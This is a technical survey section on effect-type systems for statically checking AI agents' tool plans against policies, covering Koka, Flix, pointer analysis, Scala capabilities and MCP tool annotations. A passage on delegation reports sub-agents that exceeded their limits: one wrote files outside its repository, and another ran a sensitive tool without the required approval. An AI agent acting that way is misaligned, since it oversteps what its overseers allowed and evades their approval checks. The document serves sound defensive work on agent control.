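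Balik and colleagues designed an inference algorithm that combines subeffecting with higher-rank types. It treats effects as sets, so order and repetition don't matter, and the effect of a call is the union of the effects of computing the function, computing the argument and making the call. The algorithm first runs ordinary type inference to establish which expressions are functions and what they take and return. Effect inference can then keep that structure fixed and only collect constraints between effects.

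Named functions keep some of their constraints as part of their types. If they could keep any constraint, a library function could have a type that requires IO to be within the empty effect, which is impossible. The compiler would accept the library and report the error to whoever first called the function. Balik and colleagues therefore allow only upper limits on effect variables, such as α ≤ IO. A caller can always satisfy these limits by choosing the empty effect for each variable.

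Higher-rank types can help control resources. Suppose a function opens a file, passes the handle to a function supplied by the caller, and then closes the file. The caller's function could save the handle and use it after the file is closed. To prevent this, the type can tie each handle to its own effect variable α, which exists only while the caller's function runs. The caller's function then has two effect variables, α for the handle and β for anything else it does. A set can include both variables, but a row can end in only one, so it cannot express this type directly.

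Combining higher-rank types with subeffecting creates a problem that rows of Koka's kind do not have, which is that some programs have no most general type. In one of the paper's examples, f takes a function that may perform IO, and calling f has the effect DB. The program then defines g as follows, where the annotation says that h is polymorphic in α but leaves h's effect blank:

```
let g (h : ∀α. Int → Int) = h (f h)
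```

If the blank stands for α, g has only the effect DB, but h must work for every α. If the blank stands for IO, g accepts functions that perform IO, but its own effects are then IO and DB. Neither type is a special case of the other, and code the compiler has not yet reached may allow only one of them.

The algorithm postpones such choices. It writes the uncertain part of an effect as α?p, meaning "α if p is true, and nothing otherwise", where p is a new true-or-false variable. When inference leaves the part of the program where α exists, it turns the constraints that mention α into logical formulas. For example, the requirement that α?p be within α?q becomes "if p then q". At the end, the compiler passes one large formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy it.

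Balik and colleagues prove the algorithm sound and complete with respect to their typing rules, and they checked all their results with the Rocq proof assistant. Soundness here means that the types the algorithm finds obey the rules. A safety check also requires the rules themselves to be sound, meaning that a running program never produces an effect outside its type. Balik and colleagues say standard methods can prove this, but they leave the proof out of the paper.

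Machine-checked proofs seem worthwhile in this area because errors have survived for a long time. In 1991, Jouvelot and Gifford published an algorithm for a similar problem and claimed it was sound and complete. According to Balik and colleagues, those claims are false because the algorithm makes a subtle mistake in handling variables, and they see no simple fix. *Remarks on Algebraic Reconstruction of Types and Effects* (2026) reports that the 1991 unification procedure behaves incorrectly on polymorphic types. Programmers cannot write the types that trigger the error, but the inference algorithm can construct them internally.

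The new algorithm's running time is harder to judge. Satisfying logical formulas can take exponential time in the worst case, but Balik and colleagues found the formulas easy to solve in practice when they implemented the algorithm in their language, Fram. They also found that simple heuristics often shrink the constraints or remove them altogether. These findings come from their experience with one language, not from a benchmark.

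Balik and colleagues also tried removing constraints from the types of named functions, which would make those types easier to read. Inference remains possible, but the algorithm may introduce 2ⁿ effect variables for a type with n function arrows. The type of `audit` has two arrows, so it would need four variables, and a type with ten arrows would need 1,024. The researchers call this version impractical for real programs.

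Every solution of the final formula gives a valid typing, but because there is no most general type, some of these typings may contain more effects than others. A solver that returns the first solution it finds could put IO in a plan's row when another solution would leave it out. A policy check could avoid this by adding the policy to the formula, so that the solver looks for a valid typing without mail.send or file.delete. If the typing rules are sound, one such typing is enough to accept the plan.

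### Boolean unification in Flix

The programming language Flix takes another approach, based on work by Madsen and van de Pol. Its effects are also sets, and according to Balik and colleagues, a type can contain unions, intersections and differences of effects. Flix solves equations between these expressions by Boolean unification, which finds one formula that covers every solution.

With intersections and differences available, the compiler does not have to choose between the solutions that led Leijen to reject unions. Take the earlier case, in which μ₁ ∪ μ₂ must equal the set U = {web.get, repo.read}. All nine solutions have the form

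- μ₁ = U ∩ a
- μ₂ = (U − a) ∪ (U ∩ b)

where a and b can be any sets of effects. For example, if a contains only web.get and b is empty, then μ₁ is {web.get} and μ₂ is {repo.read}. If a and b both equal U, then μ₁ and μ₂ are both U. The two formulas act as a most general solution, and later parts of the program can narrow a and b down.

In a system like this, `foo` can have the union type that Koka's design rules out. Differences also help with policies, because a type can allow every effect except mail.send without listing the others.

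Boolean unification alone would not fix `audit`, however. It can solve equations that contain unions, but if the rule for lists sets f's effect equal to that of `send_mail`, the label still reaches f, as it does in Koka. To keep f's effect separate, the language would also need subeffecting, which would let f enter the list with a smaller effect than the one in the list's element type.

Flix does not support higher-rank types, and Balik and colleagues found its effect expressions "a bit too complicated" for their purposes. They wanted programmers to see only unions. They also note that Flix and their own design both turn effect inference into a problem in Boolean algebra.

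### A measured parallel in pointer analysis

Researchers in pointer analysis have compared equality constraints with one-way constraints since the 1990s. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory location, and pointer analysis computes a set of locations each pointer may hold. *PIP* (2025) uses "sound" and "spurious" for these sets in the same sense as for rows, with locations in place of effects. But the measurements below are for pointers in C programs, not for the precision of effect rows.

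There are two classic methods. When a program copies the pointer q into p, Andersen's method requires p's set to include q's, while Steensgaard's makes the two sets equal. Horwitz and Shapiro, in *Flow-Insensitive Pointer Analysis*, show how equality goes wrong with three assignments, where `&` means "the location of":

```
x = &v1;
x = &v2;
y = &v1;
```

Because x may refer to v1 or v2, Steensgaard's method merges v1 and v2 into one item. It then reports that y may refer to v2, which never happens. The pointer x corresponds to the list in `audit`, and y to the direct call to f.

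Merging lets Steensgaard's method run in time almost proportional to the size of the program, while the worst case for Andersen's grows with the cube of that size. Horwitz and Shapiro ran both on 61 C programs of 300 to 24,300 lines. Steensgaard's method was less precise by a factor of 4 on average and 15 at worst, and Andersen's was slower by a factor of 1.5 on average and 31 at worst.

Foster and colleagues compared the methods on 27 C programs, both with one type for all of a function's calls and with a fresh type for each call. For five of the programs, the table gives the average number of locations in a pointer's set at the points where the program follows a pointer.

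| Program | Steensgaard, one type | Steensgaard, fresh types | Andersen, one type | Andersen, fresh types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compiler | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| li | 643.9 | 629.0 | 421.2 | 421.2 |
| espresso | 391.6 | 86.8 | 101.2 | 56.3 |
| assembler | 108.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| flex | 1,431.7 | 43.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

With one type per function, Steensgaard's sets were about 5 times as large as Andersen's in the median program and 230 times as large in flex. Fresh types helped Steensgaard's method a great deal on many programs but made little difference to Andersen's, presumably because Andersen's one-way constraints already prevent one caller's argument from affecting another's.

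Koka is closest to Steensgaard's method with fresh types, since it uses equations and reopens the rows of named functions. In Foster and colleagues' results, that combination was still much less precise than Andersen's method with fresh types. They suggest that improving the basic constraints may be a better use of effort than adding fresh types, which also took a lot of computation. In espresso, fresh types raised the running time of Andersen's method from 13 seconds to about 1,000.

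Foster and colleagues' timings contradict the usual view that equality constraints are faster. With one type per function, Andersen's method was faster than Steensgaard's on 26 of the 27 programs, taking 4.8 seconds on flex compared with 64.3. This may be because they built both methods on a general constraint solver and used two recent optimisations for one-way constraints, whereas Steensgaard's method is fastest with a data structure designed for merging. Whether greater precision takes more time evidently depends on how well each method is implemented.

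Later work narrowed the gap by improving equality-based analysis. In *Unification-based Pointer Analysis without Oversharing*, Kuderski, Navas and Gurfinkel (2019) kept equality but analysed each function separately for its different callers, copied less information between functions, and used the types of stored values to separate locations. Their tool was about ten times faster than SVF, a leading tool that uses one-way constraints, and sometimes more precise. SVF does not distinguish between callers, so the comparison does not show that equality itself is better. With the same information about callers and types, equality can never be more precise, because it uses all the one-way rules plus others that merge sets.

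Shapiro and Horwitz, in *Fast and Accurate Flow-Insensitive Points-To Analysis*, tried a compromise that might carry over to effect rows. They divided variables into categories and merged two variables only if both were in the same category. They then repeated the analysis with different categories and kept only the locations that appeared in every result. This is safe because each result is an upper bound, so a location missing from even one of them can be ruled out. Similarly, a policy check could run two sound effect analyses and accept a plan if either row omits the forbidden labels.

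The numbers for C programs should not carry over to tool pipelines, because C programs constantly store pointers in shared structures, while most pipeline steps call a tool by name, and Koka's fresh rows handle those calls exactly. Rows are also much smaller, so with the five labels in the example, a row with one correct label can grow to at most five times its correct length. But the number of extra labels is a poor measure of the harm, because a single spurious mail.send is enough to reject a plan.

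Speed is a weak reason to prefer equations for scripts written by agents. The shortest program in Foster and colleagues' study had 293 lines, and Andersen's method analysed it in 0.18 seconds. Effect constraints are a different problem, but a script with a few dozen tool calls would produce few of them. Leijen's practical objection to subeffecting is that the constraints become complex, but this matters mainly to programmers who have to read them in types. A policy check needs only the final row of a finished plan, so it could solve the constraints without showing them to anyone.

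## Coarse labels and aliases such as Koka's io

Even inference precise enough to keep a stray mail.send out of a row can't separate two effects that share a label. The information a row gives also depends on how much each label covers and which labels library and tool developers declare. Koka's io illustrates both problems, because the set of labels it stands for has changed since 2014.

### What io stands for

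io is an effect alias, a short name that stands for several labels. In Leijen's 2014 paper it covered exn, div, ndet (for functions such as a random number generator, whose result can differ between identical calls) and three labels for allocating, reading and writing memory in a region called ioheap. That makes six labels, none of which names the screen, the file system or the network. All input and output had the effect io, including `print`. A function that printed a greeting would have had the same row as one that deleted a directory.

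The current Koka library defines io in three steps:

- io = ⟨exn, io-noexn⟩
- io-noexn = ⟨div, io-total⟩
- io-total = ⟨ndet, console, net, fsys, ui, st⟨global⟩⟩

The label console covers printing text, net the network, fsys the file system and ui the graphics system. The last part, st⟨global⟩, is also an alias. Koka's module of primitive types defines it as reading, writing and allocating in memory shared by the whole program. Fully expanded, io has ten labels: exn, div, ndet, console, net, fsys, ui, read⟨global⟩, write⟨global⟩ and alloc⟨global⟩.

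`print` now has only the `console` label, so a function that squares a number and prints something would get the row ⟨console⟩ instead of `io`. A policy that forbids network access can accept that function. With the 2014 labels, no policy could allow printing while forbidding network access.

### An alias loses no detail

The alias io is only an abbreviation for a row of effect labels, so it does not hide them, and the compiler does not replace a smaller row such as ⟨exn, console⟩ with io. The individual labels in io also remain available. In Leijen's system, for example, `catch` removes exn from the row of the code it runs. If that row is io, the remaining row is io-noexn, which contains the other nine labels.

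An effect row loses detail when someone declares a function as io although it does less, and the compiler often can't correct the declaration. For example, the library function `host` returns the name of the environment a program is running in, such as a browser. Its body is a fragment of C, C# or JavaScript, which Koka does not analyse, so its row is whatever the author declared, in this case ndet. If the author had declared io, the function would do the same thing, but every caller's row would have ten labels instead of one. Programmers can cause the same loss in ordinary Koka code by annotating a function with io, since the typing rules allow a row to contain more than the function needs.

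Declarations can also be too narrow. The library function `unique` returns a new integer each time by reading and increasing a counter in global memory. Its row is just ndet, because the library passes the counter code through `unsafe-total`, which discards the read and write labels. This seems harmless because no other module can reach the counter, but the compiler does not check that it is. Wrongly omitting an effect can cause a miss, while an unnecessary io can cause only a false alarm, so an author who is unsure has a good reason to declare io.

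Sometimes io is accurate. Koka's standard library has a module for running other programs, and a function that can start any program needs a row about as long as the one io stands for, just as `shell` needs all five labels.

### Plans A and B with Koka's labels

Koka's current labels are finer than those of 2014 but still too coarse for the example policy. Reading the repository, writing a report and deleting a file would all have the label fsys. Downloading a page and sending mail would both have the label net. Plan A, which compares the code with security advisories, and plan B, which mails the code to an outsider, would therefore both have the row ⟨fsys, net⟩.

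Both plans use the file system and the network, so neither row contains a spurious effect, and both are perfectly precise by the earlier measure. The loss comes from the labels, and better inference cannot recover it.

The policy also has to change, because mail.send and file.delete are no longer labels. If it forbids net and fsys instead, it rejects every plan that calls any of the six tools. If it allows both, it accepts plan B, which is a miss. The table shows how many of the 32 possible rows over the original five labels correspond to each row over fsys and net, and how many of those the original policy accepts.

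| Row in Koka's labels | Original rows it could stand for | Of these, accepted by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 1 |
| fsys | 7 | 3 |
| net | 3 | 1 |
| fsys, net | 21 | 3 |

Every row except the empty one covers both acceptable and unacceptable plans, so no rule based only on fsys and net can reproduce the policy.

Coarse labels do no harm when the policy treats everything under them alike. Leijen gives an example from web programming, where one program contains both browser code and server code. The browser code has the closed row ⟨dom, div⟩, in which dom covers any side effect on the web page, and the server code has the row io. If browser code calls a function that writes to the server's log, the compiler rejects it. The label dom is very broad, but it is narrow enough for this policy, which only concerns where code may run.

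Finer labels, like those in the tool catalogue, are only a partial solution, because tool authors have to declare each extra distinction correctly and no fixed list will include every distinction a policy might need. For instance, a company might allow its agent to read one directory but not another, and repo.read covers both.

### Labels with parameters

A parameter would let one label cover many resources and still distinguish between them. Koka already has such labels for memory. Leijen's example is a function that computes Fibonacci numbers using two variables in a heap (a region of memory) h. Its body has the effect st⟨h⟩. Because h appears nowhere else in the function's type, no caller can observe changes to the variables, and the compiler removes the label. It could not do this if st had no parameter, because it could not distinguish private memory from shared memory.

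Suppose that a label files⟨d⟩ stands for access to the directory d, and that an agent has two tools:

```
read_src  : string → ⟨files⟨src⟩ | μ₁⟩ string
read_docs : string → ⟨files⟨docs⟩ | μ₂⟩ string
```

One might expect a plan that calls both to have the row ⟨files⟨src⟩, files⟨docs⟩⟩. Under the rules Leijen published in 2014, it has no row at all:

1. Both calls must have the same row, so the algorithm searches for files⟨src⟩ in the row of `read_docs`.
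2. The first label there is files⟨docs⟩. The algorithm can skip a label only if its name is different, and it ignores parameters when comparing names. Both labels are called files, so the search stops.
3. The algorithm now has to make the two parameters equal. But src and docs are different constants, so unification fails and the compiler reports a type error.

Two labels with the same name can't change places in a row, so ⟨files⟨src⟩, files⟨docs⟩⟩ and ⟨files⟨docs⟩, files⟨src⟩⟩ are different rows. The first files label must have src in the row of `read_src` and docs in the row of `read_docs`, so no search can find μ₁ and μ₂ that make the two rows equal.

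The outcome is different if the directories are still unknown. Suppose a helper takes two directories, d₁ and d₂, and reads from both. Unification sets d₁ equal to d₂, so the helper's row contains a single label, files⟨d⟩. The helper type-checks, but a plan can only pass it the same directory twice. The two variables in the Fibonacci function share the heap h in the same way, but this causes no problem because the compiler only has to check whether that heap is visible outside the function. Leijen does mention a similar limit for memory, where code cannot access references in several regions at once.

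There is a reason for the strict rule. If labels with the same name could change places, the equation

⟨files⟨d₁⟩, files⟨d₂⟩⟩ = ⟨files⟨src⟩, files⟨docs⟩⟩

would have two solutions, one with d₁ = src and the other with d₁ = docs. Inference would no longer have a single most general answer, which was the main advantage of Koka's rows over unions.

For a few directories known in advance, the simplest solution is to give each its own label, such as src.files and docs.files. These combine like any other labels. This approach doesn't work for a directory whose name the plan computes while it runs, because the compiler has no name to put in the row.

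### Effect types made for one policy

Another approach is to create an effect that covers exactly what the policy allows. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this in Haskell, whose types also record side effects. Haskell's IO is coarser than Koka's io because it isn't an alias that can be expanded into separate effects. IO permits file access, network communication and any other input or output, and if any part of a program has the type IO, so does the whole program.

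Their example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and must write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The programmer defines an effect type called BibIO, whose three operations search DBLP, fetch an entry and append an entry to a file. The agent's program must have the type BibIO. A program that calls Haskell's ordinary `writeFile` function has the type IO, so it fails the type check and never runs. The system, called ELBA, sends the error back to the language model, which tries again.

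A program has the same BibIO type whichever of the type's operations it uses, so a program that only searches has the same type as one that writes a file. In this respect BibIO is as coarse as fsys or net, but the policy permits everything BibIO covers. A separate hidden type ensures that the appended entries come from DBLP. For the repository agent, a similar type with `read_repo`, `fetch_page` and `write_report` would allow plan A and exclude plan B.

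The drawback is that someone has to write a small library for each policy. If the company later decides that some agents may search but not write, BibIO can't express this, and the programmer needs another type. Programs that start further agents are easier to handle, because a subagent called from a BibIO program must also obey BibIO. The parent can give it a stricter type but not a looser one.

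Zhou and colleagues also address the directory problem with their type RIO, which permits access only within authorised directories. A program names a location with an unforgeable token instead of a string. It can use a directory's token to make a narrower one for a file inside that directory. A call that tries to read a password file by its path fails the type check because the path is a string. A program can hold tokens for two directories without a clash because RIO has no parameter.

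However, the type RIO doesn't show which directories a program touches, and the type check can't enforce every restriction alone. Making a narrower token requires following symbolic links and rejecting any result outside the original directory, which can happen only at run time. A plan that tries to escape the directory through a symbolic link therefore passes the type check and then fails partway through, possibly after writing some files.

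Zhou and colleagues report that ELBA completed more tasks than existing systems such as CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests tool-using agents under attack. This is encouraging for the overall approach, but the comparison is between whole systems, so it does not show how much custom effect types contributed.

### Why a list of allowed effects is a poor way to exclude one

Forbidding an effect in a finished plan is easy, because the check can look for mail.send in the closed row. It is harder to forbid an effect in the type of a function that accepts other functions. Suppose a helper called `retry` repeats a failed step, and its author wants to refuse steps that send mail, since repeating them could send duplicates. Koka can't express "anything except mail.send", so the author has to list the other four labels:

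```
retry : (() → ⟨repo.read, web.get, report.write, file.delete⟩ ())
          → ⟨repo.read, web.get, report.write, file.delete⟩ ()
```

This causes two problems. First, if someone adds a tool with the new label calendar.read, `retry` rejects it until the author of `retry` updates the list, even though repeating a calendar lookup is harmless. Leijen calls this way of excluding effects less modular, but adds that it had not yet been a problem in practice.

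The other problem is a loss of precision. Because `retry` calls its argument, both must have the same row, so `retry` has all four labels whatever step it receives. A plan that calls `retry(read_repo)` has file.delete in its row, so the check rejects the plan. An open row would have kept the plan's row exact but would also have allowed `send_mail`.

*Classifying Capabilities* (Pham, Bračevac and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for Scala 3, which tracks capabilities instead of labels. A capability is a value, such as a file handle or a network connection, that gives its holder permission to do something. A function's type contains a capture set, which lists the capabilities the function may use. Two directory handles are different capabilities, so a capture set can contain both without the conflict that arises in Koka. But capture sets had the same weakness as closed rows, because they could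 only list individual capabilities, not exclude a whole category.

To fix this, Pham and colleagues assign each capability to a category, called a classifier, and arrange the classifiers in a tree. Two filters then select from a capture set. `only[C]` keeps the capabilities in category C and its subcategories, and `except[C]` removes them. The effects in the example could have a tree like this:

```
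Capability
  Outbound
    mail.send
  Files
    repo.read
    report.write
    file.delete
  Web
    web.get
```

With this tree, `retry` could accept any step `except[Outbound]`, and its type could refer to the capabilities of the step it received. `retry(read_repo)` would then have only the effects of `read_repo`. If someone later added new tools, `retry` would reject a text-message tool filed under Outbound and accept a calendar tool in a new branch, without any change to its code.

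Pham and colleagues needed both filters for Scala's standard library. A Future runs code on whichever thread is free, so the code must not depend on the thread that created the Future. Its new type therefore excludes the category ThreadLocal, including exceptions, which belong to a subcategory of it. A Try runs code and stores either the result or the exception, which it may throw again later. Its old type wrongly showed no effects, but keeping all the code's capabilities would have been too broad. With `only`, the type keeps the capability for throwing exceptions and drops the file handle.

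Exclusion must also stay correct when programmers compile modules separately. If the compiler knew of only three subcategories of A and a type excluded two of them, it might conclude that only the third was left. That conclusion would be wrong if another module added a fourth. Pham and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every category has infinitely many subcategories, so the compiler can never list all the ones that remain after an exclusion. Flix has the same problem with complements of effect sets and solves it by treating the set of all effects as a symbol that the compiler never expands. In the Scala design, two categories on different branches stay disjoint no matter what anyone adds to either.

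A tree has limits because each category has only one parent. In the tree above, a policy against irreversible actions has to exclude mail.send and file.delete separately, and it would not cover a new irreversible tool in the Web branch. Organizing the tree by reversibility would fix this but create the same problem for policies about the network. The filters also depend on correct classification. If the developer of the text-message tool files it under Web, `retry` accepts it. The older method, an allow-list, would have rejected it as unknown, which is an advantage for a safety check. A cautious policy could use exclusion for well-understood tools and still require approval for new ones.

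Pham and colleagues proved their type system safe, checked the proofs with the Lean proof assistant and added classifiers to the Scala 3 compiler. Their examples come from libraries and existing code, so they don't test how well agents or tool authors would choose categories.

### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

The four hints in the Model Context Protocol, introduced in March 2025, are the nearest thing to a shared effect vocabulary for agent tools. They describe the type of action but not the resource it affects. Plausible values for the six example tools are below. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so sending mail counts as not destructive, even though the sender can't take the message back. The fourth hint, whether repeating a call is safe, does not matter here.

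| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_repo` | yes | not applicable | no |
| `fetch_page` | yes | not applicable | yes |
| `write_report` | no | no | no |
| `send_mail` | no | no | yes |
| `delete_file` | no | yes | no |
| `shell` | no | yes | yes |

If a client combines each hint separately over a whole plan, plans A and B again look the same. Both make changes, neither is destructive and both reach the outside world. The client can tell them apart by treating each tool's combination of hints as one label. Plan B then contains a tool that makes changes in the outside world, whereas in plan A one tool reaches the outside world and a different tool makes changes. All six tools have different combinations, so a policy that forbids destructive tools and open-world tools that make changes gives the right verdict on both plans. But it would also forbid every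 other tool that changes something outside, such as one that comments on a bug report.

This works only for servers that the client trusts, and even trusted annotations had little influence as of March 2026. Model Context Protocol's blog reported that month that no client let users filter tools by annotation. The closest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 percent of users had turned on. Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open at the time, including one for marking secrets and a broader one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity.

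People also disagree about what "destructive" means. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-BENCH*, classified 128 functions from a benchmark for tool-using models. They ran each function in a simulator, compared the state before and after, and found 49 that changed it. This method is objective but can miss effects that happen only in untested states. Two people and two language models then judged which of the 49 were destructive, and all four agreed on only 38. They disagreed about actions such as overwriting a file, removing an empty directory and filing a support ticket. A majority of the first three annotators had labelled 17 functions destructive. The final list has 24 because it includes any function that at least one annotator chose.

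Kovalenko and Redchych also added the hints to the function descriptions given to eight models, without telling the models to use them. No model's accuracy changed measurably, and unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. An explicit instruction might have worked better, but they did not test one. The result suggests that a client should itself enforce a policy based on the hints instead of relying on the model to use them.

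Many tools have no hints. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the annotations of 98,291 tools from the protocol's official registry in July 2026. Although 74 percent of the tools set at least one hint, a single publisher supplied 45 percent of all the tools and set all four hints on every one. Among the remaining tools, 47.2 percent had no annotations. The destructive hint was present on 65.8 percent of all tools, mostly on read-only tools where it has no meaning, and only 3.1 percent of tools were marked as destructive. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools, so their figures describe what servers declare, not what the tools do.

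A smaller study, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), found that 58.8 percent of 2,766 tools had no annotations. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 annotated all of them and 122 annotated none. Longer plans are more likely to include an unannotated tool, which a client has to treat like `shell`. The chance that all of a plan's tools have annotations is 37 percent if they come from one randomly chosen server, about 14 percent for two servers, and about 5 percent for three. The odds are probably better for the servers people choose, since only 41.5 percent of tools lacked annotations in an earlier, hand-picked sample.

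## Steps whose effects are settled only at run time

A tool without annotations gets a full row because nobody has described what it does. Some steps need a long or full row even when they are perfectly documented, because their effects depend on a choice or text that doesn't exist until the plan runs.

### When a model picks the tool

Suppose a plan passes a question to a language model and lets the model call one tool to answer it:

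```
answer = ask("Is billing affected?", [read_repo, fetch_page])
```

The compiler can't predict which tool the model will call, so the step's row has to contain the labels of both, ⟨repo.read, web.get⟩. For a list of tools t₁ to tₖ, the row is

R(ask) = R(t₁) ∪ … ∪ R(tₖ)

which is also the row of a plan that calls every tool on the list in turn.

These labels aren't necessarily spurious. A model may react unexpectedly to an unusual file or web page, so the analysis has to assume that the model might call any of its tools. A developer may be sure that the model would never answer this question by sending mail, but a compiler can't prove it.

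The row is sound only if something stops the model from calling tools outside the list. In ETAS, Tan and colleagues make the list part of an agent's declaration, and the compiler generates code that checks each call the model proposes before the call runs.

If someone adds `send_mail` to the list, mail.send enters the row of every plan that contains the step. The check then rejects all of those plans, even ones in which the model would only have read files. When several plans share a list, a single edit to it can cause them all to be rejected, even though their code hasn't changed. An agent that searches a catalogue for new tools as it works is even harder to bound, because its row has to cover the whole catalogue.

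### Delegation to a sub-agent

A sub-agent is a second model that the agent starts for part of a task, usually with its own tool list. In the calling plan, delegation is one more tool, and its row is the union of the rows of the sub-agent's tools. Suppose the list in `ask` is [read_repo, research], where `research` starts a sub-agent that has `fetch_page` and `send_mail`. The row of `ask` is then ⟨repo.read, web.get, mail.send⟩, although the plan's author didn't put `send_mail` on the list.

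With several levels of delegation, the row at the top has to include every tool that any sub-agent below can call. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code limits delegation to one level by convention, so its sub-agents don't start further sub-agents. Even one level matters, since delegation is common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed sessions that open-source developers had logged with their coding agents, and found that the agent delegated at least one task in 48 percent of the Claude Code sessions.

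Tan and colleagues cite two bug reports in which a sub-agent did more than its parent's instructions or settings suggested. In one, a sub-agent of OpenAI's Codex was supposed to review changes without modifying anything, but it called an image generator, which saved a picture outside the repository. In the other, a sub-agent of Goose ran a sensitive tool without asking for approval, although the parent session required it. A row built from the sub-agents' tool lists would have shown in advance that the reviewer could write files. It would not have caught the missing approval, because that concerns the order of requests.

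Odersky and colleagues suggest instead that an outer agent grant a sub-agent a subset of its own capabilities, and that the compiler reject any sub-agent code that exceeds them. Delegation could then never add a label missing from the outer agent's row. They leave a full test with several agents to future work.

### One general-purpose step fills the row

A model that picks from a list can still have a short row if the list is short, but a general-purpose step has no such list. Shells and code interpreters run whatever text they receive. Browser control can do anything the user could do on a website, including sending mail from an open account. A tool that makes arbitrary web requests can delete a file on a code-hosting service. `fetch_page` has a short row because it only downloads pages. If it could send any kind of request with the user's credentials, its row would be as long as `shell`'s.

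Let ⊤ stand for the row that contains every label. For any row r,

r ∪ ⊤ = ⊤

so one such step determines the row of the whole plan. In plan C, the row grows like this:

| Step | Row so far |
|---|---|
| `fetch_page(advisories)` | web.get |
| `read_repo("billing")` | web.get, repo.read |
| `write_report(page, code)` | web.get, repo.read, report.write |
| `shell("date")` | all five labels |

If someone deleted the first three steps, the plan would only print the date, but its row would still be ⊤. Any policy that forbids at least one label rejects all of these plans.

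Longer plans have more chances to include a general-purpose step. If a share p of all steps is general-purpose and the steps are independent, the chance that an n-step plan contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Only in that case can the row leave anything out.

| Steps | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 14 | 87% | 49% | 4% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 1% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 0.1% |

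For small p, the chance falls to one half after about 0.69/p steps, which is 14 steps when p is 5 percent and 69 when it is 1 percent. In the earlier calculation, where labels accumulated from narrow tools, every plan the check rejected could produce a forbidden effect, but here many may be as harmless as plan C.

### How often agents use a shell

Five percent is far too low for coding agents. Baumann and colleagues counted almost 2 million tool calls and found that more than 45 percent were shell commands. File reads with a dedicated tool made up 14.7 percent, and edits made up 14.0 percent. The data come from developers who adopted a new logging tool early and agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16 percent of the sessions belong to that tool's own repository. The share of shell commands may therefore differ in private company code.

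*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. Running commands was the most common kind of call in both. Timing data covered 87 percent of Codex calls, and 99 percent of those used one of its shell tools, so shell tools made up at least 86 percent of all Codex calls. About a quarter of the timed calls only sent input to a command that was already running, often to wait for it or interrupt it. Excluding those calls, the shell's share of the timed calls is still almost 99 percent.

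The share depends heavily on the task. Yuan and colleagues ran two open models in Claude Code on five benchmarks. The Bash shell accounted for 21 percent of one model's calls on SWE-bench Pro, which tests software engineering, and for up to 88 percent on DABStep, which tests data analysis. Web search and fetch tools were much more prominent on GAIA, which tests general assistant tasks. The agents in *IdeaTrail* (2026), which develop research ideas, made no shell calls. Reading made up 51 percent of their calls, web retrieval made up 37 percent, and the rest were for writing, editing and searching local files.

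The table applies the formula to these shares.

| Setting | Share of shell calls | No shell call in 5 steps | No shell call in 14 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| research ideas (*IdeaTrail*) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Pro, one model (Yuan and colleagues) | 21% | 31% | 4% |
| open-source development (Baumann and colleagues) | 46% | 5% | 0.02% |
| DABStep, highest share (Yuan and colleagues) | 88% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

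The shares include only calls that models made directly, not calls inside programs the models wrote, so they are only a rough guide to tool pipelines. A script that looks up 20 employees through a typed tool might not use a shell at all. But problems can arise even in short plans. Zhu and colleagues found that agents made an average of 10.8 tool calls per user request, although the median was two, and 10% of requests needed 30 or more.

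Tool catalogues show a different pattern from call logs. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools on public Model Context Protocol servers. General-purpose tools made up 14.3 percent of the catalogue but 45.4 percent of downloads, and their share of monthly downloads rose from 41 to 50 percent between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein's category is wider than the one used here because it includes web search, which doesn't need a full row. This probably makes little difference, since 94 percent of the general-purpose downloads were of tools that can act, for example by controlling a browser or running code.

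The download figures have other weaknesses. They don't measure how often tools are called. A language model assigned the labels to whole servers, and human experts agreed with its choice between general and narrow only 72 percent of the time. The catalogue is also of little use for studying coding agents, which rarely use tools from it. Only 1.4 percent of the calls in Baumann and colleagues' data went to tools from servers that users had installed.

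### Are the steps independent?

The formula assumes that each step is equally likely to be general-purpose, whatever came before it. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) tested something close to this by comparing real sequences of tool calls with shuffled ones. Agents repeated the tool they had just used 1.02 times as often as chance would predict, a difference that was not statistically significant. But knowing one tool helped predict the next, by 1.13 times the chance level, and this result was highly significant. So the steps aren't independent, but the dependence isn't simply a matter of shell calls coming in long runs.

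Coding agents often alternate between shell calls and other steps. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) found that strong models switch back and forth between editing a file and running tests in the shell. In a strict alternation, half of the calls use the shell, so the formula gives a two-step plan a 25 percent chance of avoiding it, when the true chance is zero. If shell calls came in runs instead, more stretches of a session would be free of them, and the formula would underestimate the chance of avoiding the shell.

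Shell use also changes during a task. Yuan and colleagues found that agents mostly read at the start and mostly execute or write at the end, except on GAIA. On DABStep and SWE-bench Pro, reading and exploring often made up 60 to 80 percent of calls in the first quarter of a task and almost none in the last. Because of this shift, the formula also overestimates the chance that a whole task avoids the shell. Suppose the shell's share is 20 percent in the first half of a ten-step plan and 80 percent in the second. The chance of avoiding the shell is 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 0.01 percent, but the formula gives 0.1 percent if it uses the average share of 50 percent. A plan that covers only the reading phase is much more likely to avoid the shell.

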